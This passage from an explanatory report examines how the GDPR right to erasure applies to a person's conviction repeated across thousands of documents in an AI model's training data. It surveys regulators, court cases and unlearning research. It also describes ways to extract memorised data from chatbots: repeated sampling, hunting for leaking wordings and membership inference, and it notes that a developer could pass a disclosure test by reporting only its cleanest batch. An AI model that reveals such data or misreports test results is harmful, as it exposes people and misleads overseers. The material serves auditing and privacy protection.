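The same draft guidelines acknowledge that, with current techniques, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". The Board treats this as a reason for caution before training. It lists the difficulty among the consequences for the people concerned, and the more serious those consequences are, the harder it is for a developer to rely on legitimate interests. The draft also notes that data about convictions has special protection. On this reasoning, the developer's best defence would have been not to collect court reports about private people.

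Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the Board's candour about rights that developers can't easily give effect to, but objects that the draft doesn't always adjust its requirements to match. Developers must still respect those rights. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the draft also calls for ways to opt out before collection. These work for people who know where their data is, but Vos would have to name forums he has never visited and sites that don't exist yet, unless the developer let him opt out by name and description. The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Baker McKenzie, which expects only small changes to the draft.

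The draft's description of scraping mentions removing duplicates during cleaning to improve data quality, but doesn't connect them with memorisation or erasure. To improve accuracy, the EDPB also advises developers to use official and well-maintained sources where possible and to avoid secondary or outdated aggregators. This would also reduce duplicates, since it would exclude many of the sites that reprinted the story about Vos, though probably not the newspaper.

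In 2025 the Board also published Shrishak's expert report on erasure techniques, which dates from March 2024 and gives the author's views rather than the Board's official position. Shrishak says erasure has to cover both the training data and its influence on the model, and that developers can't begin without good records of where their data came from.

In the report, Shrishak is sceptical about tests of approximate unlearning. A common test is a membership inference attack, which is used to guess whether a given text was in the training data. If the guesses are right only about half the time, that counts as a sign of deletion. Shrishak points out that some models resist such attacks even when they haven't unlearned anything. Duplication can cause the opposite error. If the developer deletes one version of the newspaper's story but the model still trains on 50 edited versions, the attack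 may indicate that the deleted version is still in the training data.

Shrishak also cites research showing that two models trained on entirely different data can end up with similar weights. A developer therefore can't prove that it has removed a particular document by removing an influence from the weights, because another document could have had the same influence. This is normal for widely copied text, where hundreds of documents change the weights in much the same way.

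The Board's enforcement report of February 2026 is the largest official survey of how organisations handle erasure, but its main text doesn't discuss AI models or training data. Of the 764 organisations that replied, 431 were public bodies, about half of them local authorities. Most respondents had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. The results are therefore of little use for understanding developers that train on the web, although such developers would recognise several of the problems.

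Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. The EDPB accepts that changing a backup isn't always advisable, but says organisations should keep track of erasure requests and reapply them when they restore a system. A developer could treat old web snapshots the same way and remove Vos's documents each time it builds a new dataset from them.

Some organisations had partially masked personal data instead of deleting it, which the Board considers insufficient. By the same standard, a developer that removed only Vos's name from a document wouldn't have erased his data. Other organisations had closed a customer's account but kept the customer's data, believing this counted as erasure. An output filter is similar, because it blocks the data from appearing in a model's responses without changing the model itself.

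### The United Kingdom and Ireland

The UK kept the GDPR's right to erasure after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats the dataset and the model separately, much as the CNIL does. In its March 2023 guidance on AI and data protection, the ICO tells organisations that they will rarely have a good reason to refuse deletion from a training dataset, because losing one person's data hardly affects the result. This applies to Vos too, despite the number of copies. An organisation that deletes the training data doesn't have to delete models trained on it, unless the models contain the data or someone could use them to infer it.

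That last condition could help people whose data is widely copied. It would be enough for Vos that someone could use the model to work out his conviction, even from the treasurer post and the club's committee list. He wouldn't need to prove that the model had memorised any particular document. UK organisations have also had a new duty on handling data protection complaints since 23 June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026).

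Ireland matters more to Vos in practice, because many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters there and the Irish authority leads their supervision. Between 2021 and 2025, it dealt with companies about some 180 AI products and services, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Much of this work happens before a product launches. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies bring their plans to the regulator and it tries to influence the design. Most of these exchanges ended in recommendations, according to the Commission's *DPC AI Insights Report* page.

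The report has chapters on the right to object, transparency, legal basis, data minimisation and children, but no separate chapter on erasure. This may matter less than it seems for data scraped from the web, because a successful objection is the most likely route to erasure. Regulators' early involvement also helps with duplicated data, because developers can deduplicate their data, or exclude court reports about private people, far more easily before training than afterwards.

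On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced that it had stopped several companies' plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read after users connected an email or messaging account. The *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) says that such training doesn't comply with the GDPR and that the companies have committed not to do it. It also says that they may use special categories of data for training only in full compliance with the GDPR, and it reminds people that they can opt out of AI training.

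The statement covers what goes into training, not how to remove what a model has already learned. Its commitment on private messages still helps someone like Vos. If two former members of the rowing club discuss his sentence by email, he couldn't find that copy, a public index of web addresses wouldn't list it, and an opt-out in his own account wouldn't cover theirs. The limits on special categories help him less, because the GDPR covers criminal convictions in a separate article.

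## How are complaints, courts and new laws changing the duty?

Courts can reject regulators' guidance, and legislators can change the law it interprets. The best-known complaints about chatbots concern false statements, and the leading German judgment on what a model's weights contain concerns song lyrics, so Vos would have to argue from cases that differ from his own.

### Complaints about false statements

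In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI refused to correct or delete it. The Austrian authority passed the complaint to Ireland that September.

A second complaint concerned a more serious error, ChatGPT's false statement that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The answer gave his full name and included details that resembled his real life. In March 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority and asked it to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now handling that complaint too, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

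A false statement is a different problem from a true fact that thousands of pages repeat. Jansen points out that a model generates such falsehoods itself rather than reproducing them from incorrect training data. The developer therefore has no documents to find and delete, but it can sometimes fix the problem by giving the model more information. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped calling the man a murderer once it began to search the web for people, though noyb feared that the falsehood remained in the model. In Vos's case, a web search would make things worse because it would find the newspaper's story.

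The legal arguments also differ. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, but Vos can't use either rule against an accurate report of his conviction. A developer can at least argue that the public has an interest in a real conviction, whereas nobody has much interest in keeping a false murder allegation available. However, someone complaining about an invented statement may have to show that it is personal data. In Jansen's analysis, that depends on whether the statement looks like fact or fiction.

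The two problems can also overlap. If the chatbot attributed the insurance fraud to Henrik Vos the dentist, the statement would be false but based on real documents about the other man. The dentist could rely on the accuracy rule, and deleting those documents would help both men.

### The Italian case

Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI earlier than most, ordering it in March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. As one condition for lifting the order, the authority required OpenAI to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said it couldn't make corrections and offered erasure.

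In December 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million. Among other things, it found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI had set up its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, so the Italian authority sent the file to the regulator there to deal with any continuing violations. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

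The case gives Vos little to rely on, because the fine concerned how OpenAI had trained and run its service, and the authority never ordered the company to remove a particular person's data from a model. Much now depends on the Irish authority, which has received both noyb complaints and the Italian file.

### What search engines have to do

The closest precedent for requests about accurate information is *Google Spain*, a May 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed two notices about the auction of a man's property to recover social security debts. Years after he settled the debts, a Google search for his name still led to the notices. The Spanish authority took no action against the newspaper, because it had published them lawfully, but ordered Google to act.

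The Court held that a search engine is a controller in its own right. A search for someone's name gives any user an overview of that person's life that would otherwise be hard to put together, so the search engine can intrude on privacy more than the original page does. Even accurate information can become too old to justify showing. Google had to remove the links from results for the man's name, but the pages stayed online and other searches could still find them.

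In *GC and Others* (2019), the judgment that Moerel relies on, the Court applied this to criminal proceedings. A search engine has to weigh factors like the seriousness of the offence, the time that has passed and the person's role in public life. If it keeps the links, it must at least arrange the results to reflect the person's current legal position.

### How far the search model fits a chatbot

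Much of this reasoning applies to a chatbot. Asking "Who is Henrik Vos?" is like searching for his name, and the answer also gives an overview of him, written in prose. The intrusion may be even greater, because a search result leads to a dated newspaper page, while a chatbot can mention the conviction without saying it happened in 2009.

The search-engine approach is also less demanding than the tests researchers use for filters. A search engine only has to act on searches for the person's name. By analogy, a developer might meet its duty if its chatbot left out the conviction whenever someone asked about Vos by name, even if it still revealed the conviction in reply to indirect questions like those Kim and colleagues used.

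Duplication makes it harder to get links removed from a search engine, because the person asking normally has to list the address of every reprint. A filter on a chatbot's answers avoids this problem, except where the chatbot searches the web.

The comparison is weaker for what each company keeps. Google has a good reason to keep the newspaper's page in its index, because people may properly find it through other searches, and it can change what the index displays at any time. Apart from the difficulty of removing it, a developer has less reason to keep Vos's conviction in the weights, and it loses control of the weights if it publishes them. *Google Spain* therefore supports a duty to act on answers, but it is weak authority for the view that a developer never has to do anything about the model.

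### What the Munich court found in the weights

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* that a model's weights can contain a text. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in reply to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the dataset as a whole.

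The court compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and held that the texts were too long and complex to match by chance. It concluded that the weights contained the lyrics and that this was copying under copyright law, even though the model held them only as probabilities. The exception for text and data mining didn't protect OpenAI, because it covers copying for analysis, which the court found did not require whole works to remain in the finished model. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers. The judgment was open to appeal.

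A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court had ruled that an image model was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures used to train it. The cases involved different kinds of model and different statutes, but they show that courts, like data protection authorities, can disagree about how to treat model weights.

The Munich judgment is about copyright, so it doesn't decide whether weights contain personal data. But its reasoning resembles the test in the EDPB's Opinion, because the judges used the models' output to decide what the models contained. The lyrics were from famous songs and appear on many websites, so the models had probably trained on many copies of them, just as Vos's developer trained on many copies of the newspaper's story. If the chatbot can continue that story for several paragraphs, Vos could cite the judgment against the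 Hamburg authority's view that models store no personal data.

GEMA's case would help Vos less if the chatbot only states the conviction in its own words, because a short statement is more likely than a whole song to match by chance. He also couldn't bring a claim like GEMA's himself, because the newspaper or its reporter owns the copyright in the story.

### Deletion rights and deletion orders in the United States

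California has settled by statute whether AI systems can contain personal information, a question that divides European authorities. An amendment to its privacy law, signed in September 2024 and in force since January 2025, states that personal information can exist in AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The test is what the system can produce, so a developer can't avoid the law by arguing that model weights are only numbers.

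Even if Vos lived in California, other parts of the same law would probably defeat his request. The right to delete covers information that a business collected from the person, and the developer collected his conviction from news sites and forums. The law also excludes publicly available information, including information lawfully made available through widely distributed media. Wide copying would therefore weaken his case there, because it makes a fact easier to describe as public. Under the GDPR, a public fact about a person is still personal data.

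California's Delete Act comes closer to dealing with copies that reappear after deletion. Since August 2026, data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, have had to check a state deletion platform at least every 45 days. They must delete the data of people who have signed up, along with any new data they later acquire about them. Under a similar duty, AI developers would have to search each new crawl for Vos. But most developers don't sell personal data this way, and the Act excludes publicly available information.

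The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further and ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete the face recognition models it had built from users' photos. It issued similar orders in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and in 2023 against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops.

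The number of copies makes no difference to an order like this, because deleting a model removes everything in it. But these were specialised systems built on data that, according to the FTC, the companies had obtained or used improperly. An agency would find it much harder to justify deleting a general chatbot because of 2,000 documents out of 40 billion. The orders also came from enforcement cases, and a private person has no right to demand one. Deleting the model also wouldn't protect Vos if the developer trained a successor on the same dataset.

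### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The GDPR may soon change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to many of the EU's digital laws. The part on the AI Act became law in July 2026, but the part on data protection is still under negotiation (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission wanted the GDPR to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems.

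That clause had an uneven passage through the Council, where national governments negotiate. One draft dropped it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), but by September it was back, as Article 88 bis. The governments announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, gives a detailed account of the text, and three of the changes bear on erasure:

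| Subject | GDPR now | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for AI training | Many developers claim legitimate interests, but lawyers dispute this | The GDPR would name legitimate interests as a possible basis |
| Right to object under Article 21 | Covers processing based on legitimate interests or a public task | Would cover all AI processing, whatever its legal basis |
| Special categories of data, such as health data, left in training data | No exception written for AI | Developers could have such data only incidentally. They must delete what they find or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of answers and away from third parties |

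#### Objections

Vos's main route to erasure, an objection under Article 21, would survive, but critics think people would be much less protected than this suggests. According to noyb's *AI*, published two days after the agreement, the agreed text would make processing automatically lawful as long as it happened "in the context of AI". Cornelißen reads the text as still requiring developers to weigh their interests against the person's, because this balancing is part of the legal basis. The reference to Article 6 supports this reading. But once a statute names AI training as a legitimate interest, authorities and judges may well give developers the benefit of the doubt more often.

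The Council has added no real safeguard on objections, noyb argues, because the right to object applies anyway. This is correct for most web scraping, which already relies on legitimate interests. If Cornelißen's account is right, the addition would help people whose data a developer processes on another basis, such as a contract, but would do nothing new for Vos.

His other argument, that the processing was unlawful, would become narrower, because he could no longer say that AI training has no possible basis in Article 6. He could still rely on Article 10, because the exception for leftover data doesn't cover convictions. Oddly, a developer could then have clearer permission to tolerate stray health data than stray data about convictions.

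#### Leftover sensitive data

The rule on leftover data would write into the GDPR that blocking an answer can sometimes replace deletion, an idea that so far appears mainly in guidance. If the 2,000 documents disclosed Vos's illness instead of a conviction, the developer would have to delete the 1,788 it had found. It would probably say that deleting the data from a model it had already trained was technically impossible, and install a filter.

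The duty to delete applies only to the data a developer finds, so a developer that searches badly has less to delete. Unless regulators or Parliament add a standard for the search, no one would be responsible for missing the 212 documents. The requirement to keep the data away from third parties could be stricter than the duty to delete. If a model's weights contain personal data, a developer that publishes the weights could breach this requirement, even if it filters the output of its own chatbot.

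#### Other changes to the GDPR

The Council rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EU's data protection bodies had also opposed the plan. The governments instead added rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a recipient that can't identify the people in it. A developer that bought a news archive with the names removed might try to rely on this rule, but that should fail for Vos's story, because anyone can search the web for the town, the year and the offence to identify Vos.

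The position would also simplify how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Someone whose data keeps reappearing has good reason to make more than one request. If Vos sent a new request each time he found another reprint, a developer might call the fifth one excessive.

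#### Critics and timetable

In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, said the AI clause was unnecessary, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. If legislators kept it, they wanted more clarity on the right to object. They also asked how far the exception for leftover sensitive data would reach. Latvia told the other governments, in comments collected by the Council of the EU, that an exception for a single technology could undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), teachers' unions also object to the use of students' and educators' data.

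In September, noyb's *KI* published German drafting proposals that, by its account, would have cut people's rights to information, correction and erasure against AI companies. Cornelißen's account of the agreed text mentions no cut to erasure. According to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany's vote was hardly a defence of people like Vos, since its complaints included the lack of an impact assessment.

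The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's two lead negotiators are working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagree about the aim. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wants real deregulation. Talks with the Council can begin only after Parliament has agreed its position, so a request Vos sends now falls under the current GDPR.

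## What would meaningful compliance look like?

*Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) points out that the GDPR gives Vos a right to erasure but doesn't define a test for what remains of his data in a trained model. Lawyers and researchers have proposed at least four standards. A developer could meet one and fail the others, so it has to decide which to aim for before replying to him.

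### Competing standards

The least demanding standard requires the developer to delete the source texts from its dataset but not to change the model. The UK's ICO comes close to this position. Deletion stops the developer from training on the texts again or passing them on. It may be enough for a fact that appears in a single document, since the model probably didn't retain it. When 2,000 documents mention the conviction, the developer misses some copies, and the conviction remains strongly memorised in the existing model.

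Computer scientists usually prefer equivalence to a reference model as the standard. Juliussen and colleagues argue that the GDPR entitles people to this. *Forget Me Not?* (2026), a US law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, similarly argues that if regulators read the right to erasure literally, only exact unlearning or a method with a mathematical guarantee would give a defensible assurance that the data is gone.

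Hutson and colleagues also rank the methods by how well each withstands an attack. A filter works only if users don't try to get round it, and approximate unlearning may hold against an attacker with limited resources. They consider only exact removal credible if the weights leak. But the ranking assumes the developer has found all the data, whereas Vos's developer missed 212 documents. They acknowledge that a model can forget a document and still reveal its facts from other sources, but their ranking doesn't reflect this.

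Equivalence is also hard to measure, even without duplicates. Membership inference tests compare the deleted texts with texts the model never saw, and a score near 0.5 counts as forgetting. To check one such test, Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 texts, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original models on all but 200 of them. The retrained models should have scored about 0.5 on those 200. They did with one collection of texts, but with another the score fell as low as 0.122, so models that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted texts failed the test.

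The comparison texts seem to have caused one of the failures. When the researchers replaced them with unused texts from the same pool as the deleted ones, the score rose from 0.257 to 0.523. To test for the newspaper's story about Vos, a developer would therefore need similar court reports that the model had never seen, which are hard to find when the model has been trained on most of the web.

Gulati and Wunder then tried three approximate methods on a model and set of texts where the test worked. To pass, a method had to bring the score close to 0.5, move the model at least half as far on the deleted texts as retraining did, and do little damage elsewhere. None of the settings they tried passed.

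A third standard is a low rate of disclosure in tests. Moerel's proposal to block outputs and the CNIL's condition that developers show that their filters work both point towards this standard. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice told Google to prevent people in the EU from reaching delisted links through a search for the person's name, or "at the very least, seriously discourage" them. A developer can meet this standard without finding the copies, though duplication makes that harder. The standard also doesn't cover the texts the company still holds, or a model that other people run without the filter.

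The last standard is reasonable effort. Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators might consider whether the developer took reasonable steps, and not seek massive fines if the output still comes close to the removed information. Hutson and colleagues think regulators could accept state-of-the-art unlearning if the model no longer predictably reveals the information, but would expect a finding of non-compliance if the model could still give someone's exact home address. This standard doesn't require developers to do the impossible. But like the Council's proposed rule on leftover sensitive data, it rewards a careless search unless it also specifies how the developer must search.

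The developer can combine these standards, since they suit different parts of the system. It can apply deletion to the dataset, a tested rate to the chatbot and an effort standard to the search, and use reference models to check its methods in small experiments. Hutson and colleagues recommend a similar combination of exact methods for legally significant removals and filters for everyday protection.

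### A staged response to Vos

The developer should start by recording what the system reveals about Vos, because a filter applied first would hide the evidence. To do this, the developer asks the system about him and about invented people, with retrieval on and off. Graßhoff and colleagues note that people can send a request without establishing that a model contains their data, so Vos doesn't have to prove this first.

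Staufer's WikiMem method could also reveal an association too weak to appear in a few hundred answers. Its sentences cover 243 kinds of fact, including "convicted of", so the developer could compare insurance fraud with 100 other offences.

The same day, the developer should add a filter for his name in combination with the conviction, and exclude the pages it knows about from retrieval. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) shows why retrieval matters. It examined a small model designed to keep facts in an external database, and concluded that what such a system forgets depends mainly on whoever runs the database. If a business customer has connected the chatbot to its own news archive, the CNIL's guidance says people have to take their requests to that customer, and the developer should at least tell Vos this.

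The developer's next step is to search for copies, and Vos can help it estimate how many the search missed. He knows of 20 pages, and the developer could run its search without his list, then check how many of the 20 it found. If it found 18, or 90%, the 1,788 documents it found overall suggest a total of nearly 2,000. With only 20 pages, this estimate is rough, and the number missed could be anywhere from about 20 to about 830. The estimate of missed documents is probably also too low, because the pages Vos knows about are likely to name him and be easy to find.

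The developer deletes what it found and keeps a secure record so it can repeat the search before the next training run, which has to start from scratch. Hutson and colleagues discuss handling requests in batches, but note that a company with an ordinary database couldn't wait a year to act on an objection. They think lawmakers may need to set an acceptable delay for models. Until they do, the developer should give Vos a date. It could try approximate unlearning in the meantime, but should keep the result only if it passes retraining and compression tests and doesn't damage what the model knows about other people.

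The developer must also notify the companies that received the data, including those that received the model if its weights contain the data. Hutson and colleagues want developers to list every model derived from the original and correct or retrain each one. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and these smaller models are easy to overlook because they could learn about the conviction without training on any of the 2,000 documents. The CNIL also suggests announcing new versions publicly, so that people can see how far a company has acted on their requests.

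The developer should test again after each release, including releases of a compressed version of the model or a new search index, since either could make the conviction reappear.

### What 300 clean answers can show

For these tests, the developer could ask the chatbot 300 questions and count the answers that reveal the conviction. If the true disclosure rate is p, the chance of getting no disclosures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. So if none of the 300 answers reveals the conviction, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

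A disclosure rate of 1% may still be too high. If people ask 1,000 relevant questions a month, that rate would mean an average of ten disclosures a month. The true number may be zero, but the test can't rule out ten.

| Questions asked, with no disclosure | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | Average disclosures per 1,000 questions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
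| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The calculation also requires independent questions, drawn at random from the kinds people ask. If the developer writes 30 questions and asks each ten times, it may learn little more than it would by asking each once. The developer should start a new conversation for each question and use the chatbot's normal settings. Whoever checks the answers must also identify disclosures reliably. If the checker misses a fifth of them, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

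A developer could also pass by repeating the test and reporting only the best result. If the system reveals the personal data in 1% of its answers, a batch of 300 questions will produce no leaks about one time in 20. A developer that runs 20 batches has nearly a two-in-three chance of getting at least one with no leaks. Developers should therefore decide in advance how many questions to ask, write new ones after every change to the filter, and report every batch.

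### Why the limit doesn't hold for a determined questioner

A limit of 1% applies to the average over ordinary questions, but a determined questioner can choose what to ask. Suppose one wording in 200 always makes the model output the conviction and the others never do. The average rate is then 0.5%, below the limit, and a test of 300 random questions has about a 22% chance of missing that wording. Someone who finds it gets the conviction every time and can post the wording online.

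Repeating one question also works, because chatbots' answers are partly random. If the answer to a question reveals the conviction 1% of the time, asking it 64 times gives a 47% chance of at least one disclosure, and asking it 300 times gives a 95% chance.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in models after unlearning. Most tests use only the model's most likely token at each step, so they miss less likely answers that the model can still produce. The researchers sampled many answers to each question and scored the most revealing one. In almost all settings, leakage rose sharply with the number of answers sampled. Once a model produced the first token of the hidden information, it often completed the rest with high confidence.

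Repeated sampling also produces lucky guesses. One question in the study asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. After unlearning, three models produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 attempts. The reference model did too, perhaps because 669 is easy to guess. A questioner who gets 64 different answers may not know which is right. This uncertainty protects Vos less, because the details of his conviction are hard to guess.

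Reisizadeh and colleagues also developed a method that repeatedly questions the model during unlearning and adds its most revealing answers to the forget set. On TOFU's invented authors, it kept leakage close to zero even with 128 answers per question. Like other successes on TOFU, this result may not carry over to a story with 2,000 copies in the training data.

The developer should therefore report deliberate attacks separately from the 300 questions. It could give a few skilled testers two days to extract the conviction, then tell Vos whether they succeeded. This would show how much work an attacker needs to do, which Bogen and colleagues expect to matter when regulators judge a filter, but it wouldn't produce a percentage.

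### Who checks the developer

Vos can't verify most of this himself. Hutson and colleagues say that current methods can't always prove unlearning, and that people will have to rely on the company's word unless regulators require outside testing. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) proposes that auditors check deletions and penalise failures. It cites the face recognition company Clearview AI as having kept personal data after explicit requests to delete it.

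An auditor with access to the model before and after unlearning could compare the two. In *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), the provider measures how much the likelihood of each text changed, and checks whether the texts it was asked to remove stand out from those it kept. This measure could mislead in Vos's case. If unlearning also weakened what the model had learned from the 212 missed copies, which is what he wants, the deleted and retained texts would be harder to tell apart. An auditor should also ask about the search for copies, and could hide a few known copies in the dataset to see how many the developer finds.

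### What to tell him

With invented test results, an honest reply to Vos might read:

> Before we acted, our chatbot mentioned your conviction in 36 of 300 test conversations. After we added a filter, the chatbot mentioned it in none of 300 new ones. The true rate could still be as high as 1%, and someone who tries hard may get round the filter. We found and deleted 1,788 documents. By a rough estimate, we probably missed about 200 more. Our current model was trained on all of them, and the filter doesn't change that. We will search again before we train our next model, planned for March, and will send you the new test results. We have told the 14 companies that use our model. We can't remove the newspaper's page or change other companies' chatbots.

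This is less comforting than "We have erased your data", but Vos can act on it. He could send more links, contact the newspaper or complain to the data protection authority. If the chatbot mentions the conviction again, he also has a record to compare the new output with.

### The same scheme in four cases

#### A private person with few copies

Suppose a woman asks a developer to erase details of her divorce, which appear in three documents. The developer can probably find all three from their web addresses, and a model trained on the whole web is unlikely to have learned anything from them. If so, the existing model already behaves much like the reference model, and deleting the texts almost fully meets her request. The developer should still test the model. If the tests find nothing, a permanent filter would do more harm than good, because the developer would have to keep her details on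 file for no benefit. Excluding the pages from retrieval matters more.

#### A private person in a viral story

Vos is in this position, although his story has mostly stopped spreading. Someone filmed shouting at a bus driver last month might already be in 50,000 documents, with more appearing every day. If the developer catches the same share as it did for Vos, it will miss about 5,300, more than twice the number Vos appeared in originally. Retraining may then make little difference, and the developer shouldn't suggest otherwise. It has to rely mainly on the filter, and it should run the final search just before training starts. The public's interest in the story may also fade, so if the developer refuses the request now, it should set a date to reconsider it.

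#### A public figure

Suppose a former minister asks a developer to remove a fraud conviction and a home address. The developer should treat these as separate requests. The conviction concerns how the minister used public office, so the developer can probably refuse to remove it, but must explain why. The address serves little public purpose, so the developer should filter it and delete the copies it finds.

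Search engines already make distinctions like this. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to delist web addresses, 84% of them from private individuals, according to figures cited by Staufer. Approval rates range from 3.4% to 34.4% for categories such as political or professional information, and from 48.2% to 96.8% for more sensitive categories such as crime and home addresses. Duplication also makes unlearning a poor choice for the minister's conviction, because the model has linked it to many other facts about public life.

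#### A false claim

The chatbot tells a patient that Henrik Vos the dentist was convicted of fraud. As with the false murder accusation in Norway, the developer may have nothing to delete, and even a reference model might make the same error. The CNIL gives false accusations of crime as an example of the harm developers must weigh.

Hutson and colleagues argue that false information often needs correction as well as forgetting. The developer could train the model on accurate statements about the dentist, although, judging by the evidence on repetition, it would need many of them, in varied wording. Testing also differs here, because the checker has to count every accusation as a failure, even a lucky or random guess, and look for accusations of any crime, not only fraud.

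He should ask for erasure as well as correction. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that a company that has made data public has a duty to alert other controllers about erasure requests, but not about corrections.

### Does this excuse unlawful training?

Critics could say that staged compliance lets a company train on whatever data it likes and fix violations later. Hutson and colleagues share this worry. They note that a model can keep the benefit of unlawfully collected data after the company deletes the data, and they warn against an attitude of "we can always unlearn later".

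The staged response deals with the harm to Vos and shouldn't affect any penalty for how the developer collected his data. Hutson and colleagues note that a company may face penalties even if it unlearns the data. They cite the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend on the most serious remedy, deleting the model. He would consider how culpable the company was, how much the data contributed to the model, and whether a milder remedy would work.

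If a court judges each person's case separately, the second of these factors will always favour the developer. Vos's documents contributed almost nothing to the model, but the developer may have collected data about millions of people in the same way, and their data together contributed a great deal. A regulator investigating the whole dataset can take this into account, but a court deciding one erasure request can't.

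Staged compliance also needs a deadline, or the temporary filter will become permanent. Hutson and colleagues suggest settlements that require a company to remove the data if feasible and otherwise delete the model. For a single person's request, if the developer misses the retraining deadline, a regulator could instead stop it from supplying the old model to new customers.

### Can small developers afford it?

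Many of the steps cost little. A developer can ask 300 questions in an afternoon and deploy a simple filter within minutes. Checking 3,000 answers takes longer, but the developer can reuse the checking software for the next request. Searching a web-scale dataset and retraining a large model are far more expensive.

Most small companies do neither, because they adapt a model that someone else trained. They can filter their own product, search their own fine-tuning data and pass the request to the original developer. They depend on that developer for a corrected model, so there is good reason for the contract to require one. Larger companies don't always find compliance easier. Hutson and colleagues observe that a start-up may be able to rebuild a small model when a large technology company can't practically retrain a huge one on demand.

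A small developer that trains its own model from scratch has a stronger case for relief. It could share the cost of searching by using a public dataset whose maintainer handles erasure requests for everyone, although the maintainer would also miss copies. It could also remove court reports about private people before training, which would mean running a classifier only once on each new batch of data.
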